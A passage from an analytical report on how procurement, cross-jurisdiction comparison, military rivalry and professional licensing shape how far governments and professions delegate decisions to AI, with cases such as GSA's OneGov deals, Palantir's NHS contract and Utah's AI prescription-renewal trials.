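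Failures like Robodebt attract lawsuits, journalists and inquiries. Many agencies have correctly automated routine tax and pension calculations for decades without attracting such attention. The three scandals therefore show that agencies without rivals can delegate badly and on a huge scale, but they don't show how often this happens.

Case reports also miss failures that were never publicized. Amsterdam's welfare office spent years building a model to select benefit applications for investigation, and took great care to make it fair. In a 2023 trial on real applications, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others and did no better than caseworkers, so the city dropped it. Few people knew about this until Lighthouse Reports and its partners published an investigation in 2025. A city less open to outside scrutiny could have kept the same model, or dropped it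 without the public hearing of it.

Mistakes in a claimant's favour are even less likely to surface, because the person who gains has no reason to appeal. Some agencies don't know how often their systems are wrong. Michigan discovered its 93 percent error rate only by reviewing the cases, more than a year after it had promised to put people back in charge of them.

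## Government contracts and software suppliers

Private companies helped build the fraud software that Michigan's unemployment agency relied on, and claimants later sued some of those companies. Like most public bodies, the agency had no rivals but bought from firms that did. Public bodies buy software, call centres, cleaning and much else from firms that have to win contracts to survive, and those firms may delegate work to AI that the public body would have left to people.

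### How much governments buy

According to the OECD, public procurement was 12.7 percent of GDP in its member countries in 2023, up from 12.2 percent in 2019. Governments in these countries spend a little over 40 percent of GDP in total, so procurement is roughly 30 percent of their spending.

Our World in Data's *Government procurement spending as share of GDP* (2026), which republishes the OECD series, includes services that governments buy from market producers for households, such as an operation at a private clinic, but excludes purchases by public corporations. The total also includes investment in things like roads, typically a little over 3 percent of GDP. The remaining 9 percent of GDP or so is a rough measure of outsourcing, although it covers electricity and office paper as well as services that a contractor runs entirely.

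Spending on software is harder to determine. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report by British MPs, puts the country's public spending on digital technology at over £26 billion a year. But a witness from the think tank Re:State told the committee that the government does not have a very comprehensive map of where the money goes.

### Contractors that bid on price

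A public body that outsources a service usually specifies the result, such as a number of claims decided within ten days, and leaves much of the method to the contractor. Bidders that expect AI to do more of the work can quote a lower price. A firm that wins at a fixed price per claim then keeps whatever it saves by automating further, at least until the next tender. By then its rivals will have allowed for AI in their own bids, and the public body may no longer have staff who can do the work.

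Suppose an agency wants a contractor to decide 100,000 benefit claims a year. All the figures here are invented. A reviewer costs £45,000 a year and can check 7,500 claims at 12 minutes each, so each check costs £6. A firm called Ash plans to have a person check every claim and has other costs of £300,000. Its rival, Birch, plans to let AI decide the claims and have a person check one in ten, and has other costs of £400,000.

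Ash: £300,000 + 100,000 × £6 = £900,000  
Birch: £400,000 + 10,000 × £6 = £460,000

Birch wins easily, although Ash would be cheaper if both firms did the same checks. The agency can change the ranking by requiring human review in the contract, but whether this works depends on how the requirement is worded.

| What the contract requires | Ash's bid | Birch's bid | Lowest bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
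| Nothing about review | £900,000 | £460,000 | Birch |
| A person approves every claim | £900,000 | £475,000 | Birch |
| A person spends 12 minutes on every claim | £900,000 | £1,000,000 | Ash |

Under the second rule, Birch gives its reviewers 90 seconds per claim, which costs £0.75 instead of £6. Ash has to cut its own checks or lose. The third rule removes Birch's advantage, as long as someone inspects the logs. The agency then pays £440,000 more than Birch's first bid, or £4.40 more per claim. A fixed time is a crude requirement, since some claims take two minutes and others an hour, but a vaguer one would be hard to enforce.

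Buyers can consider quality as well as price. British law, for example, requires them to choose the most advantageous tender, which need not be the cheapest. If a buyer gave the lowest price 60 points, higher prices proportionally fewer, and quality up to 40, Birch's first bid would get 60 points for price and Ash's about 31. To win, Ash would have to lead by more than 29 of the 40 points for quality, which would be hard to get from a scoring panel that may not have thought much about human review.

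Federal, state and local bodies can already buy automated contact centres off the shelf through *Buy SI*, the price list of the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term GSA now uses for AI. The list doesn't show how many callers still reach a person.

### AI inside software that agencies already use

An agency can also acquire AI without holding a tender. A routine update to its existing office software or case-management system may add an AI assistant that can, for example, summarise files, perhaps at no extra charge. Managers can often switch the assistant off, but someone has to notice it and decide to. At the next renewal, the supplier may include it in the standard package at a higher price, and an agency that doesn't want AI then has to negotiate an exception or change its software.

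GSA advises agencies considering buying AI to check whether their existing tools or cloud platforms already include it. Probably the best-documented example of AI arriving through existing software is in American hospitals, where use of the generative AI built into patient record systems nearly doubled in a year. Many hospitals presumably chose these tools deliberately, so the increase doesn't measure adoption by default. But accepting AI is much easier when the supplier already has the contract and the data.

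The suppliers with the widest reach are those whose products nearly every official uses. McCluggage argues in an opinion piece, *Forget Palantir, Microsoft is the government’s real tech problem*, that Microsoft's hold on British government systems matters more than that of Palantir, the American data analytics company that gets most of the criticism. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also names Microsoft among the few large suppliers on which the public sector depends, and finds the government "worryingly comfortable" with this dependence.

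So far, software updates have probably led agencies to delegate drafting more than anything else, because an assistant in a word processor can't grant a benefit. But a similar update to a case-management system could add a feature that recommends decisions, or makes them if the agency enables that.

### AI for a dollar

Developers have also offered AI to governments for almost nothing. In August 2025, GSA announced that federal agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each (GSA, 2025). Later that month it added Google's Gemini at $0.47 per agency. Anthropic, xAI and Perplexity made similar offers under the same purchasing programme, OneGov. By September 2026 the deals had given roughly 3.5 million federal employees access to these tools, and GSA said they had saved about $1.4 billion. GSA probably calculated this figure by comparing the deals with normal prices. If so, the true saving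 is surely smaller, because agencies would be unlikely to have bought AI for so many people at those prices.

A price of $1 removes most of the usual reasons to hesitate, because an official needs no large budget and can start before deciding what the tool is for. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*, published a few weeks before the main offers expired, the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman said she thought agencies would have trouble leaving because their staff had built their work around the tools, even where nothing technical tied them to one product. Federal purchasing rules warn against such below-cost offers, since a buyer that depends on a product has less leverage when the price goes up.

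OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices did go up in autumn 2026, while the other three suppliers kept their offers open into 2027.

| Supplier | Promotional price per agency | Terms in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 | 50% discount on usage until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40% discount on usage until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 | Same price until February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 | Same price until March 2027 |
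| Perplexity | $0.25 | Same price until March 2027 |

These terms only partly support Tillipman. Agencies now pay at least half the commercial rate for products that had cost them next to nothing, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires a minimum purchase, and an unhappy agency can still turn to a supplier that charges less than a dollar. But Carvao, writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, points out that a different supplier's AI may notice, downplay or miss different things in the same documents. An agency that switches could therefore change how it reads public comments or checks compliance without meaning to change any policy.

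Use grew quickly while the tools were cheap. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that weekly users of its government product increased about eightfold between February and October, though it doesn't give the starting number. Government employees might keep using AI even if these tools were withdrawn. In a Thomson Reuters survey cited by FedScoop, 27 percent of government professionals said they used AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

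The new contracts charge by the token, a fragment of text that the AI reads or writes. An agency with 10,000 staff who each use $20 of tokens a month at list price would pay $1.2 million a year after a 50 percent discount, where it used to pay $1. If 500 of those staff also ran AI agents that used $1,000 of tokens a month each, the bill would rise by $3 million. In *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, Wilkinson (2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm Forrester who warns that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost.

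A supplier now earns more with each task an agency delegates to AI, which it didn't under the old pricing. The agency now has a reason to ration AI, and GSA recommends setting usage limits. A finance director who sees the bill may also ask which jobs the AI is meant to replace.

### Purchasing rules

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda that encourage agencies to use AI more than they restrict its use. The first, M-25-21, tells agencies to remove obstacles to using AI. It also sets minimum requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test and monitor these systems, arrange suitable human oversight and give people a way to appeal, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

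The second, M-25-22, deals with purchasing. It favours American AI and calls for contract terms that make it easier to move data and change supplier. It also tells agencies to consider requiring bidders to disclose AI that the agency didn't ask for. This requirement would at least reveal Birch's plan before the award, but each agency decides whether to include it.

GSA still cited both memoranda in late November 2026, so no successor seems to have replaced them. Another memorandum, from December 2025, requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral, but that requirement hardly affects who makes the decisions.

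European governments worry more about where their suppliers are based. In October 2025 the European Commission adopted a strategy that encourages public bodies to use more AI and to buy European products, especially open-source ones. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) describes Britain's digital plans as potentially "at the mercy" of foreign actors. A preference for domestic suppliers may slow adoption for a while if their products are weaker or cost more. The preference doesn't itself limit delegation, because a British or French system can decide claims without review as easily as an American one.

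### Palantir and the English health service

Palantir's contract with the National Health Service (NHS) in England is a useful test of how easily a public body can leave a supplier, because the contract contains many protections against dependence. The company's Federated Data Platform connects information that hospitals hold in separate systems. Hospitals can use it, for example, to manage waiting lists or match patients with free operating theatres. NHS England awarded the contract to a consortium led by Palantir in November 2023, for up to £330 million over seven years.

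That comes to about £47 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of British public spending on digital technology, for a platform intended for up to 240 organisations. The cost is a poor measure of how much losing the platform would disrupt those organisations.

NHS England's *Contract explainer* describes the protections NHS England has in its deal with Palantir. NHS England committed only until March 2027, with options to extend by two years, then by one year, and then by another year. It can export its data at any time, and the contract includes terms for moving to another supplier. Patient records stay in the hospitals' own systems, and NHS staff develop and maintain many of the national tools. The NHS owns the data model it commissioned, while Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, the underlying commercial product.

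Formally, the government could leave the contract in 2027. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), a briefing for MPs, gives December 2026 as the deadline for telling the supplier. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged the government to leave and either develop a replacement in-house or find a British one. The committee also wanted a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. But a review concluded that changing suppliers within four months would be too disruptive, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026).

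In November the health minister James Frith told MPs that the contract would end in 2029 instead. Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, reports that the government will begin formal procurement in the second half of 2027 and expects it to take 18 months. Foreign firms may bid, but Frith did not say whether Palantir can.

This timetable is tight too. If procurement begins in July 2027, it will finish around the end of 2028, and the two-year extension runs out in March 2029. That leaves about three months for the change, and the review considered four months too few. If procurement begins in December 2027, it will finish after the extension expires. The original contract allows two more years, so ministers could postpone the exit again.

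They may also have to choose a successor without knowing how much the platform has helped. *NHS data counters claims* (Koopman, 2026) responds to findings that one of the platform's hospital tools had brought no improvement, describing NHS figures in which the tool cut delays by up to 28 percent. An independent review led by Imperial College London will deliver its final report in 2029, probably too late to affect most of the bidding.

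Dependence on a supplier can also remove competition from the next purchase. In December 2025 Britain's defence ministry signed a three-year agreement with Palantir without inviting other bids. In *Ministry of Defence*, a written answer to parliament, the minister Pollard (2026) justified this as necessary to maintain continuity of critical capabilities. The agreement is worth £240.6 million, or about £80 million a year, well above the average annual value of the NHS contract.

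### Who decides in practice

The Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement*, a public entry on the government's tender website, lists the agreement's price, dates and some performance indicators. It classifies the purchase as goods, under a code for software packages and information systems. Anyone can also request a redacted copy of the contract. The entry doesn't show whether an officer weighs the software's output, approves it unread or never sees it.

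The dollar deals produced a count of people with access to AI, but not of people who used it or of the decisions it affected. Other purchases leave even less of a record, because when a supplier adds AI to software that an agency already uses, the agency may renew the old contract under its old name.

Even a complete contract would describe only what the parties agreed to. Birch's reviewers could spend the required 12 minutes on each claim and approve every one, either because the AI was right or because they had stopped looking for mistakes. To find out which, the agency would have to plant some wrong decisions among the claims and count how many the reviewers caught.

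## Comparison with firms and rivalry between states

People can compare a public body with its neighbours, or with private firms, even when its users cannot switch to another provider. In Shleifer's theory, comparison works because the funder pays each body according to the costs of the others. Elections are a looser arrangement because voters consider many issues and can only keep or remove whoever is in charge.

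### Governors and their neighbours' taxes

The classic test of yardstick competition between politicians is Besley and Case's *Incumbent Behavior* (1995), which used data on American states from 1960 to 1988. A governor knows what public services cost but voters don't, so when taxes rise, voters can't tell whether costs went up or the governor wasted money. Taxes in neighbouring states help them judge, provided costs there are similar. In the simplest version of the model, costs in two states always move together, and a wasteful governor survives only if the neighbouring governor is wasteful too. If half of all governors are wasteful, comparison halves the number of wasteful governors who win re-election.

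An earlier working paper with the same title, by Besley and Case (1992), covered governors of 48 states who were free to run again. It counted a governor as defeated if he lost, or if he stepped down without seeking another office. Besley and Case compared each state's change in taxes over two years with the average change in bordering states. They used two datasets, one on the income tax owed by a typical couple, with 85 elections, and one on income and sales taxes per person, with 266.

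Raising taxes made governors more likely to be defeated, but an equal rise in neighbouring states almost exactly cancelled the effect in both datasets. Governors seem to have anticipated this. When neighbours raised taxes by a dollar, a state raised its own by between 7 and 65 cents, depending on the data and the method. Governors who could not run again because of term limits raised taxes by about $7 more per person, though that estimate is imprecise.

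Neighbouring states often share a recession, which could raise taxes in both even if no voter compares them. Besley and Case therefore used only the part of the neighbours' tax changes predicted by those states' own incomes, unemployment and age structure. This works only if unemployment in a neighbouring state affects a state's taxes solely through the neighbour's taxes, which is doubtful where people live in one state and work in the next.

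Later researchers looked for tax changes that neighbouring municipalities had not chosen themselves. In 2000 Finland's central government raised the minimum rates of property tax, which forced some municipalities to charge more. *Tax competition among local governments* (Lyytikäinen 2011) found that nearby municipalities did not respond, and that the older methods tended to exaggerate such responses when applied to the same data. *Identifying local tax mimicking* reports much the same contrast between methods for Germany. Lopes da Fonseca found that Portuguese municipalities copied each other's business taxes at first, apparently out of concern for the next election, but that voters did not punish anyone and the copying faded.

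The Finnish result casts more doubt on the older methods than on the theory. A voter who knows that the national government forced a neighbouring municipality to raise its tax learns nothing about local costs from the rise, so a rational voter would ignore it.

Evidence is mixed on whether voters compare their government's results with those elsewhere. Vermeir et al. (2006), in *Tax policy and yardstick voting*, cite a study of British local elections from 1979 to 1990 that found no sign that they do. Kayser and Peress observed that voters punish governments much less for a downturn when many countries have one, which suggests that they judge their economy against others. But Arel-Bundock, Blais and Dassonneville (2018), in *Do Voters Benchmark Economic Performance?*, re-examined prominent studies of this kind and concluded that the evidence does not support the idea.

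Their objection is algebraic, and a simplified case shows how the mistake can arise. Let g be growth at home and g* growth abroad, and suppose that a researcher estimates

vote = a(g − g*) + b·g*.

To show that voters care about relative growth, the researcher has to test whether b is smaller than a. A large value of a is not enough, because the equation can also be written as vote = a·g + (b − a)g*, where g is growth at home and g* is foreign growth. If voters care only about growth at home, a and b are equal and g* drops out, however large a is.

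If voters do compare, they probably overlook the quality of decisions, as a funder who counts only cost per case does, because they see their tax bills but not how officials decide claims. Besley and Case did not measure the quality of services either.

### League tables

Ministers can act on a comparison faster than voters can. From 2001 to 2005 the English government rated every hospital trust from zero to three stars, based largely on waiting times. Welsh hospitals had similar funding and organisation but no such ranking, and their managers believed that missing a target would bring extra money. *Naming and shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) used Wales to estimate what would have happened in England without the stars.

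At a typical English trust, the targets of 18, 15 and 12 months eliminated waits beyond those limits. The nine-month target reduced the number of people waiting between nine and twelve months by 67 percent. At first, some hospitals seem to have met the targets by reshuffling patients, which lengthened the average wait. Patients had little to do with the improvement, since research has found that they rarely switch hospitals because of published ratings. Managers, however, risked losing their jobs, and six of the 12 trusts that received no stars in 2001 lost their chief executives.

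Wales stopped publishing league tables of secondary schools in 2001, while England continued. According to the University of Bristol's *The success of 'naming and shaming'*, Welsh results in GCSEs, the exams taken at about 16, fell behind England's by almost two grades per pupil per year. The effect was no larger where schools had more local competitors, so it probably did not depend on parents moving their children.

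These two cases are the best evidence that comparison can change a public service whose users stay where they are. They also suggest that the effect depends on managers facing consequences. Besley and colleagues note that publishing performance figures has often achieved little by itself, for example in Norwegian primary schools and American healthcare. English hospital managers, by contrast, faced public embarrassment and could lose their jobs.

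A ministry that ranked benefit offices by how quickly they decided claims could push the slowest towards AI within a year or two. If the ranking also counted decisions overturned on appeal, those offices would have more reason to keep careful reviewers.

### Public services beside private ones

Many people use both a bank's app and a tax office's website, so they can compare the two even though they can't switch from one to the other. Carrasco, Littig and colleagues (2026), in *Citizens Are Open to Public AI Services. Governments Must Seize the Opportunity*, report a survey by the consultancy BCG of regular internet users in 44 countries. Nearly three quarters expected online government services to match those of companies such as Google and Amazon, or of the best banks and airlines.

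Governments did surprisingly well when people compared their services directly with private ones. In countries that BCG surveyed in both 2016 and 2026, people who rated government services above private ones outnumbered those who rated them below by 11 percentage points in 2016 and 33 in 2026. But net satisfaction with government services fell from 79 to 66 percent over the same decade. People may have become even less happy with private services, or they may now expect more from both.

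Carrasco and colleagues at BCG conclude that governments risk more by adopting AI too slowly than too quickly. They found lower satisfaction in countries where people thought the government was adopting AI too slowly, but not in countries where people thought it was moving too fast. However, someone annoyed by a tax website may well call the government slow at everything, including AI. BCG also advises governments on digital services and stands to gain if they adopt AI faster.

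The same survey found little support for removing people from decisions. Of the respondents, 66 percent were comfortable with chatbots and similar assistants, but only 52 percent were comfortable with AI deciding who gets access to a public service, the lowest figure of the nine uses surveyed. About two thirds wanted a person involved in every case or at least in complex ones, and 22 percent were happy to leave everything to AI. If governments respond to these opinions, they will feel more pressure to provide quick answers late at night than to let AI refuse claims.

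### Government AI rankings

Governments can also compare themselves with each other. The best-known ranking, the Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights, scores 195 countries on 69 indicators, and public-sector adoption is one of its six main parts.

At least one government has made its rank an official target. The President of the Republic of Uzbekistan's *Priority tasks defined for the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2026) reports that the country climbed 25 places to 62nd and aims to reach the top 50 by 2030. That means overtaking 12 countries, some of which are presumably also trying to climb. Under its AI strategy, Uzbekistan also aims for 10 percent of the services on its public services portal to use AI. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, in *+14 spots in a year*, celebrates a similar climb and says it aims for the country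 to be among the top three for AI adoption in the public sector.

Such targets show that rankings matter to officials, but a government can improve its score by publishing a strategy, training staff or building a data centre, without handing any decisions to AI. The rankings are at least as consistent with imitation as with yardstick competition. The Uzbek target for the services portal is more concrete, though it doesn't specify what the AI in those services has to do.

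Another ranking, the Public Sector AI Adoption Index, uses officials' answers, apparently from ITIF's survey of public servants. Public First, a research company, lists Singapore, Saudi Arabia and India as advanced adopters and praises the clear permission that Saudi officials report. The Center for Data Innovation's *Saudi Arabia ranks first globally in public sector AI adoption* puts Germany, France and Japan among the cautious adopters, where AI use is largely limited or specialist. Higher scores are meant to indicate better conditions for effective use. A country that held back to keep officials in charge would score badly for it, and its ministers would have to explain why the country was behind.

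### The Tony Blair Institute's estimate

Some comparisons are between a public service and what it might be if it used AI as fully as possible. In *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024), the Tony Blair Institute estimated that AI could partly automate more than 40 percent of the tasks of British public employees and save a fifth of their time. The institute then excluded teachers, doctors, nurses and others in short supply, assuming nobody would lay them off, and still estimated a possible saving of a sixth of the workforce's time, or £41 billion a year. Running costs would reduce this to £37 billion. The government could keep the money by cutting about a million workers, or spend it on more frontline staff.

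The institute produced these figures by having GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, read descriptions of tasks in nearly 1,000 American occupations and judge which tasks AI could help with. PC Gamer's *AI predicts that AI job automation is beneficial* reports that experts interviewed by the news site 404 Media doubted that an AI model could reliably judge how useful AI would be. According to *The Tony Blair Institute did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results* (2024), the institute replied that it had based its approach on earlier academic papers and empirical research.

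Using a model to sort thousands of task descriptions is reasonable if people then check its answers against real work. The institute compared its results for management analysts and project managers with an experiment on similar tasks and found them close. But both are desk jobs, so the comparison is little evidence that the results hold for care workers or police officers. In the later French trial of an AI assistant, even the time saved on writing and summarising, which suit AI well, was less than the one-fifth saving the institute expected across all work.

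BABL AI's *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work* describes another study that reached almost the same headline number. Education had the highest exposure, at 49 percent, while healthcare had 33 percent. Support doesn't necessarily mean delegation, however, since a teacher who uses AI to help with half her tasks may still do all of them herself.

It is hard to show that either number influenced a budget. The British Treasury's savings plan gives no figure for AI, and nothing in it indicates that the institute's estimate shaped the total. The Dutch parliament called for AI to raise productivity by 20 percent, which resembles the institute's estimate of a fifth of time saved. The resemblance may be a coincidence, and the two figures are not equivalent, because saving a fifth of everyone's time would raise output per hour by 25 percent.

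It is better documented that public agencies are compared with private employers on pay and recruitment. Denmark, for example, uses a formula that ties public pay to private pay. It is less clear how an agency responds when it can't match private pay. The Tony Blair Institute counted 2.3 million British public employees in professions with severe shortages, nearly 40 percent of the total, and expected AI to reduce their unpaid overtime. If so, hospitals and schools would adopt AI to cope with vacancies, and no one would lose a job. A hospital that had learned to manage with fewer nurses might also stop advertising the vacant posts.

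### Military rivals

Defence is the clearest case in which a state can lose to a competitor. On 30 September 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Each service will also set up its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

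The Pentagon plans to set up its Autonomous Warfare Command quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that aims for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon plans to consult Congress about new powers before the end of December and to propose a commander by 7 January. A new command of this type needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

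The officials in charge want cheap unmanned equipment that wins "the cost exchange". In an example with invented prices, if a $20,000 drone forces an enemy to fire a $1 million missile, the enemy spends fifty times as much. The officials named the project after Agincourt, where English archers defeated a larger French army in 1415. Vincent adds that France eventually won the war.

Numbers like these also create pressure to delegate. An army needs 1,000 pilots to fly 1,000 drones if each pilot flies one, but only 50 if each supervises 20. The enemy can also jam the radio link that a remote pilot depends on. An army might therefore let software steer, then choose among targets, and eventually fire, taking each step because a rival already has. But the word "autonomous" covers all three steps, and the milestones that Vincent lists concern commanders, careers and legal powers rather than which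 decisions a machine may make.

### Talk of human control

Governments have begun to discuss limits on delegating to AI. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China's account of the talks called for AI to remain "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement included this agreement.

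Even a written promise would be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a person's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight. The word "involved" is also vague enough to cover an officer who approves a list of 200 targets in ten minutes.

At a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November, governments agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If the American command and the experts both keep to their timetables, the command will have been operating for over a year before the experts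 finish.

### From defence to civilian offices

Kulveit and colleagues expect this rivalry to reach well beyond defence, and some evidence supports them. The Pentagon is testing AI for deciding how to classify and handle sensitive information, which is essentially office work. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a memo justified the trial by saying the old procedures were "endangering" the department's mission. Officials could make a similar case for procurement, payroll or veterans' claims. Classification decisions can also affect civilians, since they determine what the public may read.

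Rivalry between states can also push civilian offices to use AI by squeezing their budgets. Suppose a government that spends 40 percent of GDP has to raise defence spending by 1 percent of GDP without raising taxes or borrowing more. It then has to cut its other spending by roughly 2.5 percent, and a housing department may turn to AI to cope with the cut.

Ukraine is at war and also trying to lead the world in civilian use of AI, so it looks like the strongest example of spread. However, the war may have sped up an existing policy, since Ukraine launched Diia, the app through which Ukrainians use many government services, in 2020, two years before the full-scale Russian invasion.

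The opposite view is that rivalry between states mostly affects defence, because a foreign power gains little when a town council is slow to issue parking permits. The Dutch job cuts, for example, spare defence and fall mostly on offices that have little to do with foreign rivals. New Zealand's public bodies doubled their planned and current uses of AI in a year, although the country faces nothing like the military pressure on Ukraine. Convenience and tight budgets can explain both cases without foreign rivalry.

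Rivalry between states can slow civilian adoption, because some European governments are wary of foreign AI. The Dutch say they will favour domestic and European suppliers, according to The Straits Times. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in September 2026 that the public really dislikes its private data, particularly on health, "going to foreign billionaires". A health service with that worry might wait years for a domestic product, while a defence ministry more worried about falling behind than about dependence might buy from an American supplier.

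## Licensed professions and the law

Unlike a tax office, a solicitor or a family doctor can lose clients to a rival, because the law shelters these professions only from rivals without a licence. Whether licensing keeps people in charge depends on what the rules forbid, and on whether regulators leave those rules in place once AI can do the work.

### What a licence forbids

Every American state makes it illegal to practise medicine without a licence. States also reserve legal work for lawyers, usually including advice on a specific person's case. England reserves only a short list of legal activities, including conducting litigation and applying for probate, so a software company may sell most legal advice without authorisation.

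Some acts also need a licensed professional's signature. Pharmacists normally can't dispense a prescription drug without a prescriber's order, and a lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that she has made reasonable inquiries into it. If the work is bad, clients can sue her and the regulator can take away her licence. Ownership rules are meant to protect her judgment from investors. Nearly every American state bars people who aren't lawyers from owning a law firm, and many have similar rules against companies practising medicine, though these rules have large gaps.

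None of these rules forbids a licence holder to use AI. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers may use generative AI if they understand its limits, protect their clients' secrets and check the results. In 2023, two New York lawyers gave a court several decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 for failing to check the citations and then standing by them. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool.

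A solicitor could let AI do the research, the drafting and most of the thinking, and still comply with every rule if she read the result properly. Her liability gives her a reason to read it, which the officials who ran Robodebt mostly lacked. But nobody checks that she reads it, and a client who can't judge legal work may never find out if she doesn't.

### AI providers with a regulator's approval

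In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm in England and Wales to provide regulated legal services purely through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court, up to trial. Its software can't propose case law, because language models too often invent it. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. The SRA's chief executive, Paul Philip, argued that regulators could not "pull up the drawbridge" when so many people and small businesses struggle to get legal help.

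Garfield takes each step only after the client approves it. This keeps a person in the process, but the client usually knows less law than anyone else involved. The SRA also requires supervision, with closer oversight during the launch phase, though it doesn't say that a solicitor reads every letter.

Two American states have instead let non-lawyers own businesses that provide legal services. In 2020 Utah's supreme court created a regulatory sandbox, in which such businesses could operate under supervision without some of the usual rules. Arizona abolished its ownership ban from January 2021, and in 2025 it licensed a law firm owned by the accounting company KPMG. Neither state did this mainly because of AI. But partners in a traditional firm who automate legal work are automating their own jobs, which gives them a reason to hesitate that outside owners don't have.

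### Utah's trial of AI prescriptions

Utah has gone further in medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a profession's regulator to set aside rules for one company for a limited time. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions under such an agreement. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the service covers about 190 drugs, and the patient picks one that a clinician has already prescribed, answers a chatbot's questions and pays $4. The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose, and the service excludes controlled substances.

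A licensed doctor's name still appears on every prescription renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed text despite its title, suspends the ban on unlicensed practice. In it, the state also promises not to discipline a clinician whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. For the licensing authority, the signature therefore no longer carries the duty that used to come with it, though patients can still sue.

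Doctors check the first 250 prescriptions before the pharmacy receives them and the next 1,000 afterwards, then check only samples. The first stage originally required 250 prescriptions in total, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter rule that requires 250 for each group of drugs.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor, who worked for Doctronic, agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. Doctronic also gives a higher figure of 97 percent, which counts a renewal as correct if either the first doctor or a second one approved it. At these rates, for every 1,000 requests, the first doctor would disagree with about 65 recommended renewals, and about 22 would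 have neither doctor's approval. In Legion Health's similar trial of AI renewals for psychiatric drugs, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98 percent agreement in the first stage.

The AI passed the other 28 percent of cases to a doctor, and reviewers thought it had been too cautious in nearly a third of them. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more. The doctors' reviews also show the company which cases it might stop sending to doctors. According to state data cited by Nonalgorithmic, the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests from January to September. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern.

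Utah's medical board, which one would expect to defend the profession's boundary, had no veto. In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the trial. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) defended the safeguards and objected that the board had acted outside a public meeting. The trial continued, and the board now has a working group that comments on proposals.

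Utah's best argument is that a patient who gets a renewal from AI might otherwise have had only a brief review by a doctor they didn't know, or no medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that doctors often approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at each patient. Pharmacists in Utah may already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's consent, and about 22 percent of the state's adults have no primary care provider.

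The memo concedes that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which these drugs treat. It plays down the danger because the list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory tests. But it also proposes blood tests for people taking chlorthalidone, which is on the list, and critics have named other listed drugs that need tests, including the thyroid drug levothyroxine.

In October 2026 Utah announced a wider set of trials, including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The acne system may diagnose mild cases and prescribe creams. Two doctors must approve each prescription at first, but if the system performs well, monthly checks of at least 10 percent will eventually be enough. Within a year, Utah had moved from letting AI repeat a doctor's decision to letting it make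 a new one, though in a field where mistakes do little harm. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that such designs make human review episodic instead of continuous.

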